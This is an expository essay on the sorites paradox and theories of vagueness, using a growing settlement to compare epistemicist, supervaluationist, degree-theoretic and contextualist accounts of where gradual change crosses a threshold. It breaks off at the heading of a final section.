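# Vague Thresholds and Identifiable Endpoints in Gradual Change

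## Gradual change and the sorites argument

Many changes happen in steps so small that no single one seems to matter. A village grows into a city one resident at a time, a man goes bald hair by hair, and a factory can lose its whole workforce job by job. Philosophers have studied such changes mainly through the sorites argument, an ancient puzzle named after *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. The argument starts from the premise that one grain of wheat cannot make the difference between a heap and something less, and concludes that no amount of wheat is a heap. The same reasoning works on most words for the stages of a change. This causes practical problems as well as logical ones, because laws and budgets depend on those words.

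Suppose a settlement starts with one inhabitant and gains one more at a time until it has a million. Suppose also that only the number of inhabitants determines whether it is a city (real definitions use much more). It is not a city at the start, and it is one at the end. But someone who had recorded every arrival would be no better able than anyone else to say when it became a city.

### Four questions in one

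The question "when did it become a city?" is difficult partly because it combines several questions. One is whether there is a boundary at all. A sharp boundary would fall between two neighbouring cases, so that a settlement of, say, 40,212 inhabitants was not a city but one of 40,213 was.

Such a boundary could exist even if no one could find it, because some facts can't be known. For example, a definite number of people slept in the settlement on any given night before record-keeping began, but no one can now find out what that number was.

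Whether a boundary is sharp and whether anything depends on it are separate questions. If a finance ministry pays a grant to every place with at least 50,000 residents, the threshold is sharp and public, and a lot of money depends on it, although the 50,000th resident may change nothing else about the place. Nobody can name the second at which it gets dark, but a driver without headlights still needs to be home before nightfall.

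Not every gradual change has an endpoint. Population growth has none, since for any number of inhabitants there is a larger one. A settlement that loses its people reaches an endpoint at zero inhabitants, which people can recognise without a theory of vagueness.

A threshold is a point or zone in a gradual change at which its classification or consequences change. This includes both the ministry's 50,000 and the half hour in which it gets dark. An endpoint is a state at which a change is complete because the scale it moves along goes no further. An endpoint can be easy to identify even when a threshold is not. When a town empties, for example, the last departure may be easy to date even if nobody can say when in its decline it stopped being a town.

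### Vagueness and what resembles it

"City" is a vague word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A settlement of 30,000 people might be a borderline case of a city. This definition leaves open why such cases are unclear. In a 1902 dictionary entry, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed the uncertainty to the speaker's habits of language, which he considered indeterminate, and expressly not to anyone's ignorance. Theories of vagueness differ on whether he was right, so his explanation is better left out of the definition.

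Ignorance of the facts can look like vagueness. The same entry follows the philosopher Roy Sorensen in distinguishing cases that are borderline only relative to some method of inquiry from cases that are borderline absolutely. Its example is a boy who looks as if he might be obese. His mother can work out his body mass index, and if that leaves her unsure, she can try a weight-for-height chart. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle the matter. The same distinction applies to the settlement. A traveller on a hill may not be able to tell whether 5,000 or 50,000 people live below him, but he can find out from a census. If the census returns 30,000 and he still wonders whether the place is a city, more counting won't settle the question.

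Failing to see where a change passes from one stage to the next is weak evidence that there is no boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that anyone can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage down to where it stops, even though the question sounds unanswerable. Before giving up on finding a boundary, one has to ask what further inquiry could turn up.

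Vagueness is also different from ambiguity. "Child" can mean someone's offspring or someone immature, and a speaker can clear up this ambiguity by saying which she means. She cannot remove the word's vagueness in the same way, because intending "child" to mean "person under eighteen" doesn't make that its literal meaning. If she uses it that way, her listeners will understand that she is departing from ordinary usage for a special purpose. The ministry that sets its threshold at 50,000 does the same with "city". People can judge its choice by how simple, convenient, or close to ordinary usage it is, but the choice doesn't reveal what the ordinary word meant all along. Vagueness also differs from generality, since "prime number" covers infinitely many things but has no borderline cases.

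Finally, a word may depend on several dimensions at once, which is different from being vague. Two visitors can agree on every fact about a settlement and still disagree about whether it is a city because one considers only its population while the other looks for a market and a theatre. They disagree about which features matter and how much. They could settle that dispute by agreeing to consider only population, but "city" would still be vague, since the settlement of 30,000 would be as doubtful as before. A rule can also combine several dimensions without being vague. An airline's rule for hand luggage may combine length, width, depth and weight and still leave no suitcase in doubt.

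### The argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) gives three conditions for a sorites argument about a word. There must be a finite number of values, ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies. Neighbouring values must be indistinguishable or differ only slightly. The word must be true of the value at one end and false of the value at the other. Values that meet these conditions form a sorites series. For example, the populations from 1 to 1,000,000 form a sorites series for "not a city".

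The sorites argument depends on what the philosopher Crispin Wright, writing in the 1970s, called tolerance, the apparent rule that a very small difference cannot decide whether a vague word applies. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which took its conditions from Jonathan Barnes, required only that neighbouring cases *seem* alike as far as the word is concerned. It is safer to say only that they seem alike, because if small differences really never mattered, the only way to solve the paradox would be to give up logic or the word.

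In its simplest form, the argument applies tolerance one step at a time:

- A settlement of 1 inhabitant is not a city.
- If a settlement of 1 inhabitant is not a city, then a settlement of 2 is not.
- If a settlement of 2 inhabitants is not a city, then a settlement of 3 is not.
- (And so on, through every number in between.)
- If a settlement of 999,999 inhabitants is not a city, then a settlement of 1,000,000 is not.
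- Therefore, a settlement of 1,000,000 inhabitants is not a city.

This is the conditional form. Its only rule of inference is *modus ponens*, which takes one from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", and it uses that rule 999,999 times. One might object that "if" implies some strong connection between one population and the next. The ancient Stoic logicians avoided this objection by replacing "if A then B" with "not both A and not-B". The first premise then becomes the very weak claim that it is not the case that a settlement of 2 fails to be a city while a settlement of 3 is one.

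The inductive form replaces the long row of conditionals with a single general premise. Write C(n) for "a settlement of n inhabitants is a city", with ¬ for "not", → for "if … then" and ∀n for "for every number n". Then:

- ¬C(1)
- ∀n (¬C(n) → ¬C(n+1))
- Therefore, ∀n ¬C(n)

The reasoning is ordinary mathematical induction, and the conclusion is that no settlement of any size is a city.

Both forms also run backwards. If a settlement of a million is a city, and the loss of one inhabitant never stops a city from being one, then after 999,999 losses a settlement of one inhabitant is still a city. This argument uses the same tolerance premise as the forward one, because "if n+1 inhabitants make a city, then n do" is the contrapositive of "if n do not, then n+1 do not", and a conditional and its contrapositive are equivalent in classical logic. The tolerance premise therefore yields a contradiction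 when combined with the undisputed facts that one inhabitant is too few for a city and a million is enough.

### The decisive inhabitant

The obvious remedy is to deny the general premise, and there is a reason to do so that is independent of the paradox. According to the encyclopedia's entry on vagueness, the logician George Boolos observed in 1991 that such a premise has ridiculous consequences of its own. He considered the premise that a child is still a child one day later, which implies that if a one-day-old is a child, then so is the same human being at 36,500 days old. Readers may miss this because they take the premise as a loose generalisation like "people have ten toes", which can be true despite a few exceptions. The sorites argument works only if the premise has no exceptions.

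Unfortunately the denial has consequences too. To say that the general premise is false is to say that not every number n satisfies "if n inhabitants are not a city, n+1 are not". In classical logic some number must then fail the condition, and a conditional fails only when its first part is true and its second part false. So there is a number n for which

¬C(n) and C(n+1).

The line-drawing form of the argument reaches the same conclusion in a different way. Some numbers of inhabitants make a city, so there must be a smallest such number, k, which is greater than 1. A settlement of k−1 inhabitants is therefore not a city, but a settlement of k is. If k is 40,213, the 40,213th inhabitant turned the settlement into a city, even though that person may have been a newborn baby or a man renting a room for the week.

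Strictly, this gives at least one decisive inhabitant. There is exactly one only if a city never stops being a city by gaining people. Sorites series are usually one-way in this sense. Kupreeva, in *Galen's Empiricist Background*, quotes the philosopher Timothy Williamson's term "monotonic" for a series in which the right answer never changes back once it has changed. The assumption seems harmless if only headcount matters.

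Hardly anyone believes at first that a single inhabitant could be decisive. *What is real?*, a University of Notre Dame lecture on the paradox, quotes a passage from Galen, the Greek physician of the 2nd century AD, in which the speaker knows of "nothing worse and more absurd" than that one grain of wheat should determine whether there is a heap. The lecture adds that nobody has any idea how to discover such a cut-off, and that it would give a single grain or hair an importance it doesn't seem to have. A man with 423 hairs who is terrified of baldness, for example, doesn't seem to have any special reason to fear losing the next one.

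These complaints are not equally strong. Nobody can find the line, which is evidence against our knowing where it is, but it is less clear that this is evidence against its existence. The objection about a single hair is better, but it confuses two of the four questions. There could be a last hair before baldness that deserves no special fear, because a balding man minds how he looks, and one hair makes no visible difference. This doesn't make a hidden line in the use of "bald" or "city" likely, but it does mean that "one inhabitant cannot matter that much" does not yet refute the idea.

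The forced march, a version of the argument that Terence Horgan and Scott Soames discussed in the 1990s, also applies to readers who would rather just answer questions about particular settlements. A competent speaker goes through the series in order and says whether each settlement is a city. With 1 inhabitant she must say no. With 2 she must surely say the same, and so on until she either denies that a million people make a city or changes her answer somewhere. In practice she will change her answer or fall silent. But a change in her answer doesn't by itself show that the settlement's status changed at that number. If she went through the series again tomorrow, she might well stop at a different number.

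### Where the argument came from

The forced march is close to the oldest form of the puzzle, which historians usually credit to Eubulides of Miletus, a Megarian philosopher of the 4th century BC whose motives are unknown. Bobzien (2002), in *Chrysippus and the Epistemic Theory of Vagueness*, reconstructs that form as a question-and-answer game that traps the respondent either way. If he switches from "no" to "yes", he is told that he has let one added grain make a heap, and if he keeps saying "no", he ends up denying that 10,000 grains make a heap.

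The Sceptics, who doubted that anyone could be certain of anything, used this game against the Stoics. The Stoics believed that some impressions carry a guarantee of their truth, and a row of impressions, each barely different from its neighbour, could lead from one that had the guarantee to one that plainly lacked it. Chrysippus, the leading Stoic logician, filled several scrolls on the subject, but all are lost. We know mainly his advice to stop answering well before the clear cases run out. Bobzien finds no evidence that he thought this solved the puzzle, and she argues against Williamson's view that Chrysippus believed in a hidden sharp line. The Sceptics had a good reply to the advice. In Cicero's *Academica* (1933 translation), their spokesman asks why, if a Stoic may stop answering in a sorites, a wise man may not do the same everywhere else.

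Galen's *On Medical Experience* describes a dispute over the sorites argument between Rationalist physicians and Empiricists, who held that medicine rests on things seen "very many times". The Rationalist asks how many times that is, and argues that if one observation is not expertise, adding one more of the same cannot make it expertise. On Kupreeva's reading, the Empiricist replies that expertise is knowing how often a remedy works (always, mostly, half the time or rarely), not accumulating identical observations. He adds that the number of cases needed to learn this varies with the patients a doctor happens to see.

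That is a fair answer to the Rationalist's argument, because it removes the dimension on which he built his series. Somebody could make the same reply about "city" by insisting that the word was never defined by headcount. But the reply may not get rid of the problem, because the Rationalist could ask how accurately a doctor must know those proportions and build a new series on degrees of accuracy.

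Interest in the puzzle then faded for a long time. According to a 2017 essay for Oxford University Press, there is no trace of it in medieval logic and hardly any in modern logic before the 1960s. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, who helped to build modern logic, mostly set it aside because they regarded vagueness as a defect of ordinary language and held that logic did not apply to vague words. Philosophers began to study it seriously once they lost faith in an ideal language free of such defects.

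### The possible responses, and two hasty ones

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the paradox sorts the possible responses into four kinds:

- Deny that logic applies to vague words.
- Accept that logic applies, and reject at least one premise.
- Accept the premises, and deny that the conclusion follows from them.
- Accept the argument as it stands, and conclude that vague words are incoherent or apply to nothing.

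Rejecting a premise is the most common choice. The same entry warns against some philosophers' definition of vagueness as whatever gives rise to a sorites argument. Most of them think the argument contains a mistake. If somebody found the mistake, the argument would stop troubling anyone who understood the solution, but "city" would still be just as vague.

Outside philosophy, few people work through these options, and they tend to jump to one of two conclusions. One is that without a sharp line there is no difference. On this reasoning, since nobody can identify the inhabitant whose arrival turned the village into a city, "village" and "city" must be two labels for the same sort of thing. Dorothy Edgington, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, gives everyday examples of where such reasoning leads. It never matters whether one does an unwelcome task today or tomorrow,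 so the task remains undone. One chocolate makes no difference to a dieter's weight, and neither does the next one.

The other conclusion is that a real difference requires a sharp line. People who draw it reason that because a million people plainly live differently from a hundred, there must be a number at which one way of life becomes the other, and anyone who cannot name it hasn't looked hard enough. They often end up defending a round number more strongly than it deserves.

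The two conclusions are logically the same claim, although they sound like opposites and people on opposite sides of an argument use them. "If there is no sharp line, there is no difference" is the contrapositive of "if there is a difference, there is a sharp line", just as the argument about the lone hermit uses the same premise as the argument about the missing city. Anyone who accepts either inference has assumed that a real difference between two cases requires a sharp line somewhere between them. The example of the dieter gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because eating a hundred chocolates causes a measurable weight gain, yet it would be odd to look for the single chocolate that made the difference.

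## What theories of vagueness say about the boundary

Most attempts to solve the sorites reject its general premise, so they have to account for an inhabitant whose arrival made the settlement a city. Four families of theory stand out in the modern discussion, and they differ mainly in how they treat this inhabitant. Epistemicists think that he exists but that nobody can identify him. Supervaluationists accept that there was such an inhabitant but deny that it was anyone in particular. Degree theorists think that the settlement became a city by degrees, over thousands of arrivals. Contextualists think that the inhabitant who made the difference is never among those one is considering at the time.

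### Epistemicism

Epistemicists accept the classical reasoning, so they hold that exactly one conditional in the long row is false. If it is the one about 40,212 and 40,213 inhabitants, "this is a city" became true with the 40,213th arrival. Epistemicists regard vagueness as a kind of ignorance. Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen are the best-known modern defenders of this view. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, writes that even a borderline statement is either true or false, but nobody can find out which.

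He holds the view largely because it preserves classical logic and bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. It also preserves the disquotational principle, the platitude that "this is a city" is true if and only if this is a city. Iacona, in *Saying More (or Less) Than One Thing*, quotes Williamson's conclusion that either classical logic fails, or the disquotational principle does, or vagueness is a matter of knowledge. Iacona thinks one can keep both classical logic and the disquotational principle without treating vagueness as ignorance. Even so, the three-way choice helps show what the rival theories give up.

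In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, Wright (1995) says that an epistemicist must give a reason to believe that the sharp cut-offs exist and explain why we can't locate them, and why we don't even have a clear idea of what locating one would be like. Wright thought that doing both well would make the position very competitive, given how cumbersome its rivals are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness offers a reason to believe in the cut-offs. Its example is a series of bets about growing old, but the same reasoning applies to a settlement that becomes a city. Suppose a bookmaker takes bets on whether each arrival, from the 2nd to the 1,000,000th, made the settlement a city. Someone who is certain of each arrival that it didn't should be happy to bet against all 999,999. But if she won every bet, the settlement would never have become a city, so she must have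 lost one, even though the bookmaker can't tell her which. So she ought to give each arrival some small probability of having been decisive. She can normally ignore it, but if she rounds all of these probabilities down to zero, she contradicts herself. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer rejects this reasoning because he thinks ordinary probability doesn't apply to vague matters.

It is harder to explain what could have put a line at 40,213, since nobody decided on it. Williamson answers that meaning supervenes on use, so a word can't differ in meaning unless people differ in how they use it or are disposed to use it. A toy rule illustrates how this might produce an exact number. Suppose the boundary were the smallest population at which at least half of all English speakers would call a place a city if asked. That number would be exact, even though nobody chose it and it would be very hard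 to find out, and it would move if enough people changed how they use the word. Williamson doesn't claim that the real rule is anything like this simple. He compares the threshold to the weather in the distant future, which depends on too many small influences for anyone to forecast.

A further puzzle arises when use seems perfectly balanced. Speakers may be exactly as reluctant to call a place a city as to deny that it is one, yet bivalence requires one answer to be true. Williamson replies that truth and falsity aren't symmetrical. A statement is false if nothing makes it true, so if use is balanced, the place is not a city. But this raises the question of why we can't use the same rule to work out the answer in borderline cases. Presumably the epistemicist would say that we can't tell when use is exactly balanced.

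### Why nobody could find the line

Williamson derives the ignorance from a general feature of inexact knowledge. The traveller on the hill can see that more than 5,000 people live below him but can't tell 20,000 from 19,999. If he believes that there are at least 20,000, and there are exactly 20,000, he is right. But if one person had been away, he would have believed the same thing and been wrong. He is right by luck, so he doesn't know that there are at least 20,000. To know it, he needs a margin for error, so the true number must be comfortably higher.

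A speaker who has read the census knows the headcount, so her ignorance must have a different source. Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, distinguishes two ways in which a true statement could easily have been false. The world might have been slightly different, for example with fewer people in the settlement. Or speakers might have used the word slightly differently, so that the same sentence required slightly more people to be true. He attributes our ignorance in borderline cases to differences in use, because native speakers can't detect them.

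Say that the boundary is at 40,213, and someone declares that 40,213 people make a city. She is right. But if enough other speakers had been a little stricter with the word, the boundary would have been at 40,214. She would have noticed nothing, made the same declaration, and been wrong. So she doesn't know that 40,213 people make a city. With C(n) again for "a settlement of n inhabitants is a city" and K for "someone knows that", the margin-for-error principle for a margin of one inhabitant is:

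- K C(n) → C(n−1)
- K ¬C(n) → ¬C(n+1)

Let k be the smallest number of inhabitants that makes a city. Then C(k−1) is false, so nobody can know C(k). Likewise, ¬C(k) is false, so nobody can know ¬C(k−1). Finding the boundary would require knowing both, so nobody can find it. A realistic margin would be much wider than one inhabitant. If people could easily have used "city" in a way that put the boundary up to 5,000 higher or lower, nobody could know whether a settlement with 35,213 to 45,212 inhabitants is a city, although each one either is or isn't.

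The first of these formulas looks a lot like tolerance in reverse, which may be part of why tolerance is so tempting. But the K restricts the formula to cases where something is known. If someone knows that a million people make a city, it follows that 999,999 do. It doesn't follow that anyone knows that 999,999 do, and without this knowledge one can't apply the principle again. So the margin-for-error principle doesn't generate a sorites argument of its own.

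Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that the derivation fails where the quantity in question is the same in all the situations that could easily have arisen. A garrison that by law always has exactly 20,000 men might be such a case. The traveller's guess couldn't easily have gone wrong because of a change in their number, but his knowledge of it still seems inexact. Wright objects in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that Williamson has no plausible explanation of our ignorance throughout the borderline region. If people hesitate over everything from 20,000 to 80,000, a small margin around a hidden line won't explain their hesitation. Sorensen, who also believes in hidden lines, explains the ignorance by saying that nothing in the world makes a borderline statement true. He also criticizes Williamson's explanation, but Williamson (2007) replies in *Knowledge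 within the margin for error* that the criticism targets the wrong margin-for-error principles.

But most people have trouble believing in a hidden boundary, however good the explanation of why they can't see it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many commentators concede that hidden boundaries are logically possible but still find them far-fetched. Ordinary use of "city" is rough, and it is hard to see how it could separate a population of 40,212 from one of 40,213. Williamson replies that no theorist can calculate meanings from facts about use, so it is unfair to demand this only of epistemicists. That seems right, but it only shows that the objection doesn't refute epistemicism. The encyclopedia's entry on the sorites paradox adds that the rule linking use to boundaries would also have to be unknowable, since we could only check a proposed rule against the boundaries,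 which we can't know.

Our attitudes are also odd if there is a line. A mayor can hope that her town will become a city before she retires, but it is hard to imagine her hoping that tonight's birth will make it one. Nicholas Smith and Hartry Field have made similar points about guessing which hair marks the threshold of baldness and fearing that one has just become old. A simple explanation is that anyone who understands these words knows that they have no such thresholds. The epistemicist can reply, as with the bets, that the probability is too small to hope for or fear. This doesn't seem completely convincing, because people hope to win lotteries.

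### Supervaluationism

The bets show that some arrival or other must have made the difference. This falls slightly short of what the epistemicist wants to prove, because it may not mean that there is a particular arrival of which it is true that it made the difference. Supervaluationists build their theory on this distinction. On Williamson's view, as *Can vagueness cut out at any order* describes it, a language has exactly one correct sharp interpretation. Supervaluationists think that it has many acceptable ones, and that nothing in our use of words selects one of them.

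Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. He invents an adjective, "nice", whose rule makes numbers above 15 nice and numbers below 13 not nice. The rule doesn't cover 14, and there is no hidden fact about whether 14 is nice. Someone could extend the rule to make 14 nice or not nice without contradicting it. Fine thinks vague words in ordinary language are similarly unfinished.

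A precisification is one permissible way of making a vague word exact. It has to respect the clear cases, so no precisification of "city" may exclude a place with a million people. Supervaluationists count a statement as true if it is true on every precisification (which they call super-truth), false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Fine describes the idea as a principle of non-pedantry, on which "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means".

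Suppose there are only three permissible ways to sharpen "city", which require at least 30,000, 40,000, and 50,000 inhabitants respectively. An inhabitant "made the difference" if the settlement wasn't a city just before he arrived and was one just after.

| Statement | Cut-off 30,000 | Cut-off 40,000 | Cut-off 50,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 people make a city | false | false | false | false |
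| 35,000 people make a city | true | false | false | neither |
| 60,000 people make a city | true | true | true | true |
| 35,000 people make a city, or they don't | true | true | true | true |
| The 30,000th inhabitant made the difference | true | false | false | neither |
| The 40,000th inhabitant made the difference | false | true | false | neither |
| The 50,000th inhabitant made the difference | false | false | true | neither |
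| Some inhabitant made the difference | true | true | true | true |
| One more inhabitant never makes the difference | false | false | false | false |

The general premise of the sorites is false, because on each precisification some inhabitant's arrival makes the settlement a city. That inhabitant differs from one precisification to the next, so it is not true of any particular inhabitant that he made the difference. In the conditional form of the argument, three of the 999,999 conditionals are neither true nor false, and the rest are true. With a realistic number of precisifications, thousands would be neither true nor false, one for each permissible cut-off. In this example, the settlement was not a city before its 30,000th inhabitant arrived, and it was one from its 50,000th onwards. It became a city at some arrival between these, inclusive, but there is no fact about which.

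Fine suggests two reasons why the premise nevertheless seems true. First, any number someone names as the exception looks arbitrary. This has nothing to do with vagueness as such, since naming the straw that breaks a camel's back would also seem arbitrary. Second, the exception shifts from one precisification to another, so nobody can point to it.

### Connections between borderline cases

Fine's main argument for this machinery is based on penumbral connections, his term for logical relations that hold even among borderline statements. Suppose a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other, while "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Both sentences join two indefinite statements with "and", so the status of the parts doesn't determine the status of the whole.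 The status of the whole also depends on how the words could be made exact together, and no way of sharpening "pink" and "red" makes both apply to the blob. Similarly, if a place of 35,000 people counts as a city, then so does a place of 36,000, even if both are borderline.

The method also preserves the theorems of classical logic, since they hold on every precisification. But "35,000 people make a city, or they don't" is then true even though neither half is true, and "some inhabitant made the difference" is true even though it isn't true of any particular inhabitant. Critics suspect some dishonesty here, because the supervaluationist asserts that there is a number at which the settlement became a city but, when asked about it, denies that she means there is a sharp threshold.

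Her reply depends on the order of the words. The theory implies that "It is true that some inhabitant made the difference" but not that "There is some inhabitant of whom it is true that he made the difference", and only the second claim would amount to a sharp boundary. Fine supports the reply with an analogy. "John went to the bank" is ambiguous, and if John has gone fishing, it is true on one reading and false on the other. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both readings, although neither half is true on both. One objection, given in the encyclopedia's entry on vagueness, is that logicians normally insist on settling an ambiguity before they apply logic. Rosanna Keefe concedes that some of the theory's consequences are counterintuitive but argues that it still does better overall than any other theory.

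Supervaluationism also conflicts with the disquotational principle. On the cut-off of 30,000, 35,000 people make a city. But "35,000 people make a city" isn't super-true, because it is false on the other two cut-offs. So the claim "'35,000 people make a city' is true if and only if 35,000 people make a city" is false on the 30,000 cut-off and therefore isn't itself true. Supervaluationists reply that each side still entails the other, which is a weaker relation than the principle asserts. Faced with Williamson's choice, they give up the disquotational principle to avoid the ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson also points out that some familiar inferences, such as *reductio ad absurdum*, are no longer valid once the language contains a word for "definitely".

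Fine has changed his mind, and in a 2020 book he holds that a case can be borderline only relative to a range of cases, not in its own right. Someone who judges every settlement in the row must suspend judgement somewhere, but not about any particular settlement. The encyclopedia compares this to the bubble in a spirit level, which moves but never disappears. Fine now denies the long conjunction "either 1 inhabitant makes a city or not, and either 2 do or not, and so on to a million", because it implies a sharp cut-off. Williamson objects that the resulting logic rules out too many harmless inferences.

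### Degrees of truth

Supervaluationists still give every borderline settlement the same status, although one with 49,000 inhabitants seems much closer to being a city than one with 31,000. Degree theorists start from this difference. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Joseph Goguen and Lotfi Zadeh proposed replacing the two truth values of classical logic with all the numbers from 0, for completely false, to 1, for completely true. On this kind of theory, the statement that the settlement was a city became truer as people arrived, and there was no moment at which it became one.

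To see how this affects the sorites, take a row of settlements in which the starting one has 10,000 inhabitants and each of the next 1,000 has 100 more than the one before, so that the last has 110,000. Suppose that "this is not a city" is true to degree 1 of the starting settlement and loses 0.001 with every step. It is then true to degree 0.999 after one step, 0.5 after 500 steps and 0 after 1,000. A standard rule, which comes from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, says how true a conditional is when its first part is truer than its second:

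degree of "if A then B" = 1 − (degree of A − degree of B)

Each of the 1,000 conditionals is therefore true to degree 0.999. If we treat the general premise as one long conjunction and give it the degree of its least true part, as many degree theorists do, it is also true to degree 0.999, which explains why people accept it.

If A has degree a, and "if A then B" has degree c, *modus ponens* guarantees only that B has a degree of at least a + c − 1. The first step therefore lowers the guaranteed degree from 1 to 1 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.999, and the second lowers it to 0.998. Each step subtracts 0.001, so after 1,000 steps the guaranteed degree is 0. The conclusion is completely false, even though no single step contains a noticeable mistake.

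The arithmetic is similar for a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, but the probability that they all lose is 0. This doesn't require any one ticket to be more likely to win than the others.

Degree theorists disagree about whether to call the sorites invalid. On one definition, a valid argument never leads from completely true premises to a conclusion that is less than completely true. The sorites is then valid, but its conditionals aren't completely true. Kenton Machina proposed in 1976 that a valid argument's conclusion must be at least as true as its least true premise. By that standard the sorites is invalid, because every premise is true to at least degree 0.999 and the conclusion is true to degree 0.

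Critics object most to the numbers themselves. It is hard to see what could make it true to degree 0.437, rather than 0.438, that a settlement is a city. Our use of the word would seem to have to fix an exact degree for every population, which is even harder to believe than that it picks out one exact population. Mark Sainsbury, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remarked that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The calculation above also depends on the rule for combining degrees. Multiplying them instead would give 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37, after 1,000 steps. The conclusion would then have to be more than a third true, unless some of the conditionals were less true than 0.999.

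One reply is that the numbers belong to a model. Polygons with more and more sides approximate a circle better and better, but the circle itself has no corners. Dominic Hyde, for example, treats the infinite range of values as a formal device that doesn't commit him to degrees of truth. Smith, who does believe in degrees of truth, combines them with something like supervaluationism, so that a vague word has many acceptable interpretations and no single correct one. These replies make the numbers easier to accept but less informative. If 0.437 is an artefact, what remains is mostly the undisputed claim that the settlement was more of a city later than it was earlier.

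Even that ordering may fail when a word depends on several dimensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue, brightness and saturation, where there may be no answer as to which is redder. Similarly, if one settlement has more people and another has a market and a theatre, there may be no answer as to which is closer to being a city, but giving each a number from 0 to 1 would rank one above the other or make them equal.

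Penumbral connections also cause trouble. If "this is a city" is true to degree 0.5, then so is "this is not a city". Under the rule that a conjunction has the degree of its least true part, "this is a city and it isn't" is also true to degree 0.5, which seems much too high for a contradiction. Dorothy Edgington avoids this result by denying that the degrees of the parts fix the degree of the whole, which lets her keep classical logic. On one later interpretation, her degrees, which she calls verities, have the structure of probabilities. Hers is probably the most attractive version of the theory for anyone who liked the lottery comparison, but it doesn't explain where the exact numbers come from.

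### Contextualism

Contextualists, unlike the theorists discussed so far, think that a settlement's status can change while someone reasons about the row. They compare the sorites with an argument that the horizon is more than a billion metres away. The horizon is more than 1 metre away, and if it is more than n metres away, it seems to be more than n+1 metres away. A person who walks towards the horizon to find the number at which this fails will never find it, because the horizon moves as he does. Contextualists think that the boundary of "city" moves in a similar way when someone looks for it.

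Hans Kamp, who founded the approach in 1981, took a context to be the set of sentences that a speaker has already accepted. When she considers "if 40,212 people don't make a city, 40,213 don't", she must first add to the context that 40,212 don't, and she can then hardly say that one more person makes the difference. So every instance of the general premise is true in its own context. Kamp nevertheless counts the general premise as false, because adding it to the context would lead to opposite answers about the same settlement. This explains why nobody can find an exception to the premise. But it requires a new meaning for "every", since in ordinary logic a general claim is true if all of its instances are.

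Diana Raffman's 1994 version concerns the speaker in the forced march. Suppose she says "not a city" up to 38,000 and switches to "city" at 38,001. According to Raffman, if someone then asked her again about 38,000, or about 37,500, she would call those places cities too, although she had just denied it. (Raffman and two psychologists later reported an experiment that confirmed this pattern.) So she never treats two neighbouring settlements differently in the same context, even though her answer has changed. On this account, the general premise is false, and we mistake it for the true claim that neighbours get the same answer when we consider them as a pair.

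Delia Graff Fara holds that vague words are interest-relative, in that a vague word picks out whatever is significantly different for the speaker's purposes. Dandelions, for example, are weeds to someone with a lawn but not to a farmer who grows them for wine. Fara adds that we always have an interest in efficiency. If a gardener compares two cherry trees of almost the same height, telling them apart would take more effort than it is worth, so he treats them as the same. A bus company comparing a place of 40,212 people with one of 40,213 will likewise treat them as the same. Fara is also an epistemicist, because she holds that there is a sharp boundary at any given time, though never between the two cases the speaker is comparing.

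For a contextualist, the answer to "when did it become a city?" depends on who is asking and for what purpose. A bus company and a historian may get different answers. But if either tried to find the exact moment it became a city by comparing population sizes that differ only slightly, the comparison itself would move the boundary elsewhere.

### Fixing the context

Scott Soames thinks that vague words are literally indexicals, words such as "now" and "here" that refer to different times and places on different occasions. He also thinks that vague words are only partly defined, so the general premise of the sorites is neither true nor false. Jason Stanley objected in 2003 that vague words behave differently from indexicals when a speaker leaves words out. In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", the missing "now" has to refer to the same time as the spoken one. Stanley used this to build a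 sorites that contains the vague word only once. A version about settlements would be "If the first of these is not a city, then the second isn't either, and if the second isn't, then the third isn't either", and so on to the end. If "city" works like "now", its meaning can't shift partway through the sentence, yet the argument is just as puzzling as before.

Raffman replied in 2005 that vague words aren't indexicals and don't have to follow this rule. In "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", nobody takes the flea to be big by the standard for elephants, so the standard changes although "big" occurs only once. This seems to answer the objection for Raffman's version and Fara's, but not for Soames's. It is also less clear what would change the standard in Stanley's argument, because neighbouring settlements in the row are nearly identical, whereas the difference between an elephant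 and a flea is obvious.

Sainsbury suggests that presenting the premises in an apparently random order would also stop the context from shifting. A listener who hears about 61,000 and then 24,000 has no similar neighbour in mind and feels no pressure to adjust her earlier answers, yet the premises still lead to the same absurd conclusion. More generally, critics complain that contextualists explain what happens to people who work through a sorites, while the argument exists whether or not anyone works through it. For example, a sorites could start with numbers too large for anyone to think about. In defence of the contextualists, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a sorites series depends on neighbouring cases being only slightly different, and that "slightly" is partly a psychological notion.

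Raffman has since proposed a theory that doesn't need the context to change. On this theory, a vague word has many permissible stopping places even in a single context. For example, a speaker going down a list of ballerinas' ages from 60 to 20 may competently stop saying "old" at 33, 32 or 31.5. These stopping places aren't real boundaries, because a speaker who stops at a different permissible place isn't making a mistake. The general premise of the sorites is false relative to every way of using the word, since each way has a stopping place. The theory is close to supervaluationism, except that a statement about a borderline case is true relative to some ways of using the word and false relative to others, with no further super-truth.

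### Common ground

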